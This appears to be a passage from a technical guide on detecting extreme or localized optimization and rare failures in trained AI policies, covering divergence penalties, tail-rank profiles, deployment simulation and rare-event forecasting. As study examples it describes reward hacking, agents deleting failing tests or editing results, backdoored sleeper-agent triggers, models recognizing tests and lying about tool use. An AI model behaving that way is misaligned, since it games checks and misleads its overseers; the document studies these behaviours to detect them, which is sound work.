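Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action, using chi-squared divergence. They prove a guarantee for the true reward, provided that it correlates with the proxy in the situations that the base policy reaches. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy and a correlation of r,

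gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 100, as in the one-in-a-million example, the proxy reward must rise by more than 6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any gain in true reward. The paper also proves that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give such a guarantee.

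They tested the idea in five environments. In the traffic simulation, an unpenalized policy raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. The pandemic policy chose lockdown rules, and its proxy left out the political backlash against them. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The gridworld is a simple game in which a robot waters tomatoes, but it can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes look watered even when they aren't. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

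| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
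| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose, comparing situations produced nearly all of the further improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. Chi-squared helped most in the gridworld, but only when the penalty covered situations. For the chatbot, its advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The chatbot has no separate figures for situations because the two approaches are equivalent when a model gives a single response to each prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

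Picking the best penalty strength required the true reward, which developers normally don't have, although chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths. The table gives only average rewards, so it can't show whether any of the penalties prevented extreme choices in rare situations.

### Contexts outside the sample

These statistics reflect only the contexts that were sampled. In the population where one context in 1,000 has a divergence of 18 nats, a random sample of 500 contexts has about a 60% chance of including none of those rare contexts. If it includes none, the mean, the tail average and the maximum are all 0.125 nats.

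The estimate of chi-squared divergence is off by the most. With normally distributed rewards, the true average in this population is about 4 trillion, but a sample without the rare contexts gives 0.28. Missing rare contexts also affects training. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' situations apart, using only situations that one of the policies reached during training.

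## Percentile profiles: where each choice ranks among the reference's choices

Per-context divergences show where a policy departs from its reference, but not whether the departures score well. The tail rank shows this for a single choice, and a percentile profile collects the tail ranks from many contexts.

### Building a profile

1. Choose the contexts and fix a scoring function.
2. In each context, sample one action from the policy and m actions from the reference.
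3. Score all m + 1 actions.
4. Record the share of the reference's actions that score higher than the policy's, breaking ties at random.
5. Plot the recorded ranks from all contexts as a histogram.

Random tie-breaking matters when many actions get the same score. Suppose the reference passes a coding test 30 per cent of the time. If ties count as "at least as high", a copy of the reference has a tail rank of 0.3 when it passes and 1 when it fails, so its profile has two spikes. Breaking ties at random spreads the passes evenly between 0 and 0.3 and the failures evenly between 0.3 and 1.

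Raw scores aren't comparable across contexts, although they would be easier to plot. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. It therefore converts each score to a "calibrated reward", which is one minus the tail rank, with ties counting half. It proves that rescaling the scores doesn't change this number as long as their order is preserved.

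Auditors can use such profiles to check whether a company that rents out an open model is secretly serving an altered version. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take 100 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, they rank one response from the company's service against 100 from a genuine copy of the model, based on how predictable the wording is to the genuine model. An extreme rank therefore indicates odd wording rather than success at a task.

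In the experiments, anywhere from none to all of the requests went to an altered model. The test caught hidden jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, in 86 to 90 per cent of trials, averaged over those shares. For two of the models compressed to 8-bit precision, the figure was 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate.

### The shapes to expect

If the policy is a copy of the reference, its action is equally likely to have any percentile rank among the reference's actions, so the profile is flat. A quantilizer's profile is flat between 0 and q and empty above q. A maximizer's ranks cluster near zero. Localized maximization gives a flat profile with a small spike near zero.

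The table shows how many of a policy's ranks fall below each of four cut-offs, assuming that the maximized actions are rarer under the reference than the strictest cut-off.

| Policy | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Best of 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
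| Maximizer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximizer in 1 context in 1,000, copy elsewhere | 50.05% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The last row is almost the same as the first until the strictest cut-off, where it is double.

Real policies have less regular profiles. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a version of best-of-N that chooses among the N candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. As that preference strengthens, the profile changes gradually from flat to the best-of-N shape. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations and notes that they only approximated the intended distribution. In a pinball game, the quantilizers' scores showed no clear trend as q fell. A profile would show whether such a policy's choices fall in the intended top fraction.

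Developers can also train on the ranks. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each reward with the share of reference responses that score no higher, and keeps the usual KL penalty. The new rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the optimal policy's profile doesn't vary by prompt. With β = 0.1, that profile is close to the one for best of 10. The divergence is 1.3 nats on each prompt, and no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the reference.

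This removes the cause of concentration in the earlier example, where rewards varied far more in one context in 1,000 than in the rest. If raw rewards were used instead, and were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same β would shift the optimal policy by ten standard deviations. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating the constant Z(x) in that policy's formula would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

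A maximizer's ranks cluster near zero only where the reference's best actions are rare. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the divergence of best-of-n sampling never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response outscores the reference's (counting ties as half), levels off at 75 per cent. Two equally likely responses with different scores would give these figures. A maximizer always picks the better of the two, but the tail rank of that choice is 0.5.

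For tasks with several steps, it is worth ranking the final results as well as the individual steps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes with q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, every step looks mild, but some sequences of steps become ten billion times as likely as under the reference.

Balashankar and colleagues show that the win rate is the mean of the calibrated reward, which makes it one minus the mean tail rank. Like the average divergence, it can hide extreme choices that occur in only a few contexts. Maximizing the reward in 1 context out of 1,000 raises the win rate from 50 to 50.05 per cent, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than a million contexts.

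### Finding ten contexts among 10,000

Suppose a profile covers 10,000 contexts. In ten of them, the policy picks a choice that ranks in the top millionth of the reference's choices. In the other 9,990, it copies the reference. The table gives the expected number of contexts with a rank below each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Exact copy | With ten maximized contexts | Reference samples per context |
|---|---|---|---|
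| 0.01 | 100 | 110 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 11 | about 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10 | about 100,000 |

At a cut-off of 0.001, an exact copy would produce 20 or more hits only about once in 290 tries, so the excess is noticeable. But half of the 20 hits occurred by chance, and the profile doesn't show which half. At 0.00001, nearly every hit is genuine.

The last column follows from symmetry. If the policy copies the reference, its action is equally likely to take any place among the m + 1 actions, so it ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1). With 99,999 reference samples, that probability is exactly one in 100,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a particular action's tail rank is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 reference samples, none of which scores as high as that action.

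Even 100,000 samples per context would mean a billion reference actions. Special sampling methods can estimate some tiny probabilities with far fewer samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 200 evaluations for one kind of rare behaviour.

100 samples per context are enough to estimate the overall shape but not the far tail. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 in training. With that many samples, their error bound gives 95 per cent confidence that all the estimated ranks on a prompt are within 0.136 of the true ones.

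A test of the whole profile would also miss the ten contexts. Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the observed ranks and evenly spaced ones. The statistic averages 0.167 for an exact copy, and the test flags a difference when it exceeds 0.461. Ten maximized contexts would add only about 0.003 to the average, and it would take about 94 to raise it to 0.461.

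### Screen first, then repeat

A cheaper method uses the fact that a policy that maximizes in a context will do so again, while a lucky draw rarely repeats.

First, compare one policy action with 99 reference actions in every context, and flag the contexts where the policy's action comes first. This flags about 110 contexts, including the ten maximized ones. Then, in each flagged context, draw five new policy actions and 99 new reference actions. For an exact copy, the chance that all five policy actions beat all 99 reference actions is

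1 / (number of ways to choose 5 from 104) = 1 in 92 million

The ten maximized contexts will almost certainly pass and the 100 lucky ones fail. The two steps use about a million reference actions instead of a billion. They show that the policy repeatedly scores near the top, but not whether its actions are one in 1,000 or one in a million. To find out, a developer could draw 300,000 reference actions in each of the ten remaining contexts, or another three million.

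Repeating the draw also helps when training has improved the policy everywhere. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, choices in ordinary contexts rose by half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 such contexts, that alone would produce about 48 ranks below 0.001, compared with 10 for a copy of the reference, so an excess of low ranks is weak evidence of localized maximization in a trained policy. The first screen would flag roughly 300 ordinary contexts, but each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing the second screen.

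Some policies take the extreme action only part of the time. If a policy takes it half the time in a given context, the first screen has about a 50 per cent chance of flagging that context, and requiring five wins out of five would then usually reject it. A looser rule requires at least two of the five policy draws to beat every reference action. An exact copy of the reference passes this rule about once in 536 tries, while a policy that takes the extreme action half the time passes 81 per cent of the time. More policy draws in the first screen would catch more of these contexts but also raise more false alarms.

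If a policy instead takes extreme actions 1 per cent of the time in every context, the first screen flags about 199 contexts rather than 100, but very few of them pass the second screen. The main evidence is then the roughly 99 extra contexts flagged by the first screen.

Repeated draws add no information if the policy always gives the same response to the same input, as many systems do when developers turn off random sampling. Small changes to the prompt's wording can replace new draws.

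### What ranks imply about divergence

If a policy lands in the reference's top fraction q with probability s, its divergence in that context is at least

D(x) ≥ s ln(s / q) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s) / (1 − q)]

This is the same minimum as in the earlier calculations, but it now applies to any policy whose ranks someone has measured. One way to prove it uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* uses to limit how far a given divergence can raise the reward. For any function h of the actions,

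D(x) ≥ (policy's mean of h) − ln(reference's mean of eʰ)

Let h equal a constant λ for actions in the top fraction q and zero for all others. The right-hand side becomes λs − ln(1 − q + qe^λ). It is largest when e^λ = s(1 − q) / [q(1 − s)], and substituting that value gives the bound.

If five new draws in a flagged context all land in the reference's top 1 per cent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the policy lands there at least 55 per cent of the time, and so that the divergence in that context is at least 1.8 nats. The calculation needs only sampled actions and their scores, so an outsider can put a lower bound on a closed model's divergence without seeing its token probabilities, if they can sample both the model and its reference.

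The bound is tighter when applied to each context separately. In the example with ten maximized contexts, averaging the separate bounds gives 0.0138 nats, which is the true average divergence. Pooling all 10,000 ranks into one profile gives a lower bound of 0.0059 nats.

A small divergence also limits how far the mean rank can move. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that the mean reward can rise by at most √(D/2) times the maximum possible reward. If the reward is one minus the tail rank, an average divergence of 0.05 nats keeps the mean tail rank above 0.34 and the win rate below 66 per cent. The distribution of tail ranks can still have a large spike near zero within these limits.

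None of these bounds works in reverse, because a large divergence may have nothing to do with the score. The fixed polite reply from earlier diverges by 69 nats but has an ordinary rank. Training can also reward departures that don't help. In one test, Kim and colleagues applied RLRT's extra credit for unlikely tokens to wrong answers as well as right ones. The responses kept getting longer, and training collapsed at about step 40.

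### Maximization or a fixed response?

A rank near zero shows that an action scored well, but not why the policy chose it. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that the rank measure is "behaviorist" because it depends only on the result, not on how the agent reached it. A policy might have memorized a single response that happens to score highly in one context.

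We can distinguish a policy that maximizes its score from one with a fixed habit by changing the context so that a different action scores highest, then checking whether the policy switches to that action. Suppose an agent earns points for each test that its program passes, and in one project it always deletes the failing tests. The developers can change the rules so that a missing test counts as a failure, but leave the results file open to editing. An agent that maximizes its score would start editing the results, while one with a fixed habit would keep deleting tests even though this now lowers its score.

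The agent must be able to discover the change, for example from the task instructions. The developers also need new reference samples, because the change affects the reference's scores too. And the change may remove whatever cue set off the behaviour. Measuring the divergence again helps to recognize that case:

| Policy's choice after the change | Divergence | Tail rank | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
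| A new action that now scores highest | High | Near zero | Maximization |
| The same action as before | High | Ordinary or poor | Fixed response |
| The reference's usual actions | Low | Ordinary | The change removed the cue |

A model trained to print one phrase whenever it sees a trigger falls in the second row. If the reference would print that phrase once in a trillion tries, the divergence on inputs with the trigger is 27.6 nats, but the model prints the phrase regardless of which action scores best.

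One change is rarely enough, because an agent that habitually deletes any file blocking its progress would pass some versions of the test without pursuing the score in general. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats optimization as the better explanation when people can disturb a system in so many ways that they can no longer predict its steps but can still predict its result. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it "wants" to predicts no more than saying that it always does. The evidence is therefore strongest when the agent reaches a top score despite several obstacles that each require a different action.

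### Ranks depend on the score

Any action can look extreme if the score is designed to fit it. A particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. If that sequence scores 1 and every other sequence scores 0, its tail rank is also about one in a billion, although nobody was trying to produce it. By the same reasoning, the model with the trigger phrase perfectly maximizes how often it prints that phrase.

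The usual comparisons between models have the same weakness. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines the win rate under the true reward and points out that using a learned reward instead gives the win rate under that learned reward. The two can give opposite results. In all three of Carey's environments, the agents trained to maximize the stated reward earned a lot of it but did badly under the true reward. One environment rewarded a simulated hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. Its ranks would be near zero under the stated reward and poor under the true one.

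Developers can choose the score used to rank choices before they look at the results, and they usually have good candidates, such as the reward used in training, the task's own score, or a second reward model. Balashankar and colleagues trained with one reward model and evaluated with a larger one, which agreed with human preferences about 77 per cent of the time. If a choice ranks near zero under the training reward but not under an independent judge, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward.

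Developers who try many scores need to allow for more false alarms. With 20 scores and a cut-off of 0.00001, an exact copy would produce about 2 false alarms in 10,000 contexts, compared with 0.1 for a single score.

If nobody knows what a policy might be maximizing, a developer can still infer a score from its behaviour. *Measuring Optimization Power* requires that preferences guessed from some of the evidence predict the rest better than a simpler description would. A developer could propose a score after reading half of the flagged contexts, then compute tail ranks under it in the other half. A score invented to fit the first half would usually give ordinary ranks in the second.

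Ranks also don't show how much better one choice is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second-best of three outcomes, which has the same rank whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A one-in-a-million choice may be only slightly better than an ordinary one, so it helps to record raw scores beside the ranks.

A policy might maximize something that nobody has thought to score, such as the number of accounts it can access. Its profile under the task score could then be flat, but the per-context divergence would still be large because it is computed without a score. Contexts with high divergence and ordinary ranks are therefore good places to look for what the scoring function leaves out.

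## How many ordinary inputs must be sampled

Divergences and tail ranks can reveal an extreme choice only in a context that someone has sampled. Suppose a policy makes extreme choices in a share e of the contexts that arise in ordinary use, and a developer draws N contexts at random from that use. The chance that at least one of them is an extreme context is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

The chance of drawing at least one context of a kind that makes up a fraction e of requests reaches 95 per cent when the number of draws, N, is about 3/e, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If such contexts make up 1 in 10,000 requests, N is about 30,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, even very rare contexts come up often.

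| Share of contexts (e) | Draws for a 95% chance of one | Occurrences in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 25 |

The rule also works in reverse. If 30,000 random contexts contain no extreme choice, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that contexts with one make up less than about 1 in 10,000 of ordinary use, which could still mean tens of thousands a day.

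The figure of 3/e draws assumes that sampling an extreme context once is enough to detect the extreme choice. If the policy makes that choice only half the time, and the developer samples one response per context, the number of draws doubles to 6/e. If the developer's grader also misses four out of five extreme choices, the number rises to 30/e. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary, as described earlier, requires fewer draws.

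### When test inputs differ from real use

The share e must be measured in the distribution that the developer samples. Suppose a kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 of real use but only one in a million of the source of the test inputs. A sample of 30,000 has a 3 per cent chance of including even one. If the source contains no such requests, a larger sample doesn't help.

If the test inputs match real use except that they lack this one kind of request, their KL divergence from real use is only 0.0001 nats. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove more generally that two distributions of inputs can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still produce worst risks that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough.

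Old conversations are one common source of mismatch between sampled inputs and real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. About 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a greeting. A developer would be very unlikely to discover an agent's habit of deleting backups by replaying these conversations, however many they used.

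### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to draw test inputs from its own recent traffic, which it calls deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
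4. Measure the rate of each known kind with a fixed grader, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models. Replaying conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves differently because it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 99 to 100 per cent of conventional tests.

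The researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and they found no new ones. They assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they wanted 95 per cent confidence of noticing every new kind if there were up to ten. Each kind could then have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an expected count of about 20. The audit could therefore detect new kinds that occurred at a rate of at least 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003 per cent.

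Requiring ten sightings thus raises the number of inputs needed from 3/e to 20/e. By the same standard, replaying the roughly 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.2 could rule out new kinds of behaviour only down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare would appear once on average in 200,000 conversations, with a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

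The forecasts were useful for behaviours above the floor. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty, did so in 7 of the 13. Across all tracked categories, including misaligned actions such as lying about tools, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases with changes that large. With smaller changes included, its predictions for disallowed content were correct in 20 of 27 cases.

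The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the model passes off arithmetic as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast.

Williams and colleagues traced this error by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The prompts then came from the right model, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay. Most of the largest errors, including this one, did come from the replay, and the researchers suspect this was mainly because they ran the model through different software from the live service. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A model's context includes its tools and what they return, so a replay can reproduce every word of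 a conversation and still put the model in a different context.

Agents make this harder, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. For coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulating model could also see the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and examples of past tool output, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

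The main study also left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. If a policy makes extreme choices only when a user attaches a spreadsheet, the sample would contain none of those conversations, and the 0.003 per cent threshold would not apply to them.

For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling some kinds of conversation more heavily and correcting the estimates afterwards. Suppose extreme contexts make up 1 in 10,000 requests, and all of them are in the 1 per cent of traffic where an agent has permission to delete files. Within that traffic they make up 1 in 100 requests, so 300 draws are enough instead of 30,000. But if the extreme contexts are elsewhere, concentrating on that traffic makes them harder to find.

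### Forecasting beyond the sample

Another approach uses near misses. A prompt that leads to a harmful response once in 1,000 tries will probably look safe in a test with one response per prompt, but its probability of harm can still help predict worse prompts that the test did not include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be.

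They first choose a behaviour and measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to that prompt shows the behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all be close to zero. Next, they plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the points in the far tail fall close to a straight line. They fit that line and extend it to rarer prompts.

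Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top prompt has a probability of one in 1,000. A straight line through those two points gives the last two rows of this table:

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
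| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.24 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.55 | 18% |

With one response per prompt, the developer would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet a deployment of 100,000 prompts is forecast to include one that produces a failure about 18 per cent of the time. The same calculation could work for extreme choices in general, if the behaviour is defined as choosing an action in the top 1 in 1,000 of the reference's actions.

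Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they usually defined the behaviour as producing one exact sentence, whose probability they could read directly from the model.

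The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. That is large, but it fell as the sample grew, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the test prompts, instead of a line to the top ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

The direction of the errors matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, and the log-normal curve's were too low 72 per cent of the time. The log-normal curve is shaped mostly by ordinary prompts, which were a poor guide to the worst ones.

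The forecasts did better on behaviours with higher probabilities. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for those from the log-normal curve.

### An isolated trigger leaves no trace

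The line works when the worst prompts are more extreme versions of prompts in the sample. This is true of many attempts to get around a model's safety training, where a slightly more persuasive prompt is slightly more likely to succeed. The line can fail when a trigger changes the model's behaviour abruptly. For example, the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained insert security flaws when the prompt gives a certain year, and prompts that give other years may show no sign of this.

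Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the table come from a population where 1 prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that always causes the behaviour. There is a 99 per cent chance that the sample contains no trigger. In that case, the scores and the forecast are the same as they would be for a model without the trigger. The developer still expects a worst case of about 18 per cent in 100,000 prompts, even though there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them contains the trigger. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, a better forecasting formula cannot help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

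Noise in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the pattern that Jones and colleagues found. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The forecast is too low when the test set is missing a rare, risky kind of input.

The forecast can also fail on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one sample, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The test and "deployment" prompts came from the same collection, so a change in what users asked cannot explain the result.

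Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a line through its highest scores on a small set of inputs correctly predicts its highest scores on a larger one. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4. It also cut the highest probability of revealing the password about 400-fold on average, while the model's KL divergence from the original was only 0.00046.

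However, the training needs examples of the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on kinds of input included in the training, so the method offers no protection against a trigger that nobody has thought to include.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an input causes it in only a few of the model's responses. The localized policy from the earlier example fails on rare inputs, since it always takes an extreme action in 1 context out of 10,000. If a model complies with one particular harmful request once in 10,000 tries, the failure is a rare output. Both failures may have the same overall rate, but they require different methods.

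For rare inputs, some methods find where failures are common and sample there. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes one that gradually shifts its sampling towards inputs that models get wrong, then reweights the results to estimate the error rate on the original inputs. For models that fail on 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of inputs, its estimates have a standard error of about 1 per cent of the error rate. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 failures to reach that precision, and therefore 10 million to 100 million inputs.

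Eshra and colleagues, whose September 2026 method needs only a model's responses, approach the tail in stages. They generate 1,000 artificial prompts and keep the 10 per cent with the most extreme responses. They vary those prompts to produce others that are at least as extreme, keep the top 10 per cent again, and so on. Each full stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. In one test, the question was how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 6,000 tokens. The cut-off rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and finally 6,000. The estimate was about 1 in 4,300, from 3,700 responses. (Runs of only 200 responses were enough only when at least a tenth of the prompts caused the behaviour.)

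This method works because response length can rise gradually. If a trigger makes a model write 6,000 tokens but similar prompts get normal answers, the early stages have no gradual increase to follow. The method returns prompts that cause the behaviour, but they are strings of tokens derived from a small language model, not requests from users. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as comparisons under a fixed set of artificial prompts, not as rates to expect in real use.

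Searching directly over text also gets harder as the inputs get rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) measured how often a random input would make a particular token the most likely one in small models. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion. For the rarest tokens, existing methods that search over input text often found no such input and gave an estimate of zero. The paper's method instead searches over the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token. This usually avoids zero estimates, but it finds activations, not a prompt that would produce them.

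### Estimating rare outputs on a known prompt

Once a developer has a particular prompt, there are several ways to measure a rare response to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal state, sample responses from that version, and correct for the change:

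estimate = average of [original model's probability ÷ unsafe model's probability] over all sampled responses, with harmless responses counted as zero

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. If the two models word their harmful answers alike, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate of the original model's rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model has a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful answers.

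Real weights vary a lot, but the method still matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters. The results also show that a single response can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling, 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer.

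Small changes in wording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For the model Phi-4, one rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the probability from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a close paraphrase, and a test set can include a request but miss the wording that produces the harmful answer.

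The same correction can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to measure tail ranks. A developer can sample from the trained policy, weight each response by the reference's probability divided by the policy's, and count only responses that score at least as well as the choice in question. If the policy always picks from the reference's top one in a million, in the reference's own proportions, every weight is one in a million, and a handful of responses replaces millions of draws from the reference. But the policy must cover all the reference's high-scoring responses. If it always gives the same 100-token reply, the estimate equals the reference's probability for that reply, which makes an ordinary answer look far more extreme than it is.

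Logit path extrapolation also uses an unsafe version of the model, but it blends the two models' logits at each token instead of reweighting. Logits are the raw numbers that a language model turns into token probabilities. The method starts with mostly the unsafe model's logits and measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request as the original model's share increases. Once the compliance rate is below about 50 per cent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line, which can be extended to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if the rate is 32 per cent when the original model's share is 0.5, 10 per cent at 0.6 and 3.2 per cent at 0.7, the line reaches 0.1 per cent at a share of 1.

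In a test on Qwen 3 4B, the method was given requests that had all looked safe in the first 100 tries. It had to separate those the model never complied with in 100,000 tries from those it complied with at least once. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. The straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

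Both methods can go wrong if the unsafe version fails in a different way from the original. Suppose the original model deletes a backup with one command once in 100,000 tries and with another once in a million. If the unsafe version almost always uses the second command, importance sampling will usually miss the first, and the blends will barely reflect it. Either estimate could then be near one in a million, about ten times too low.

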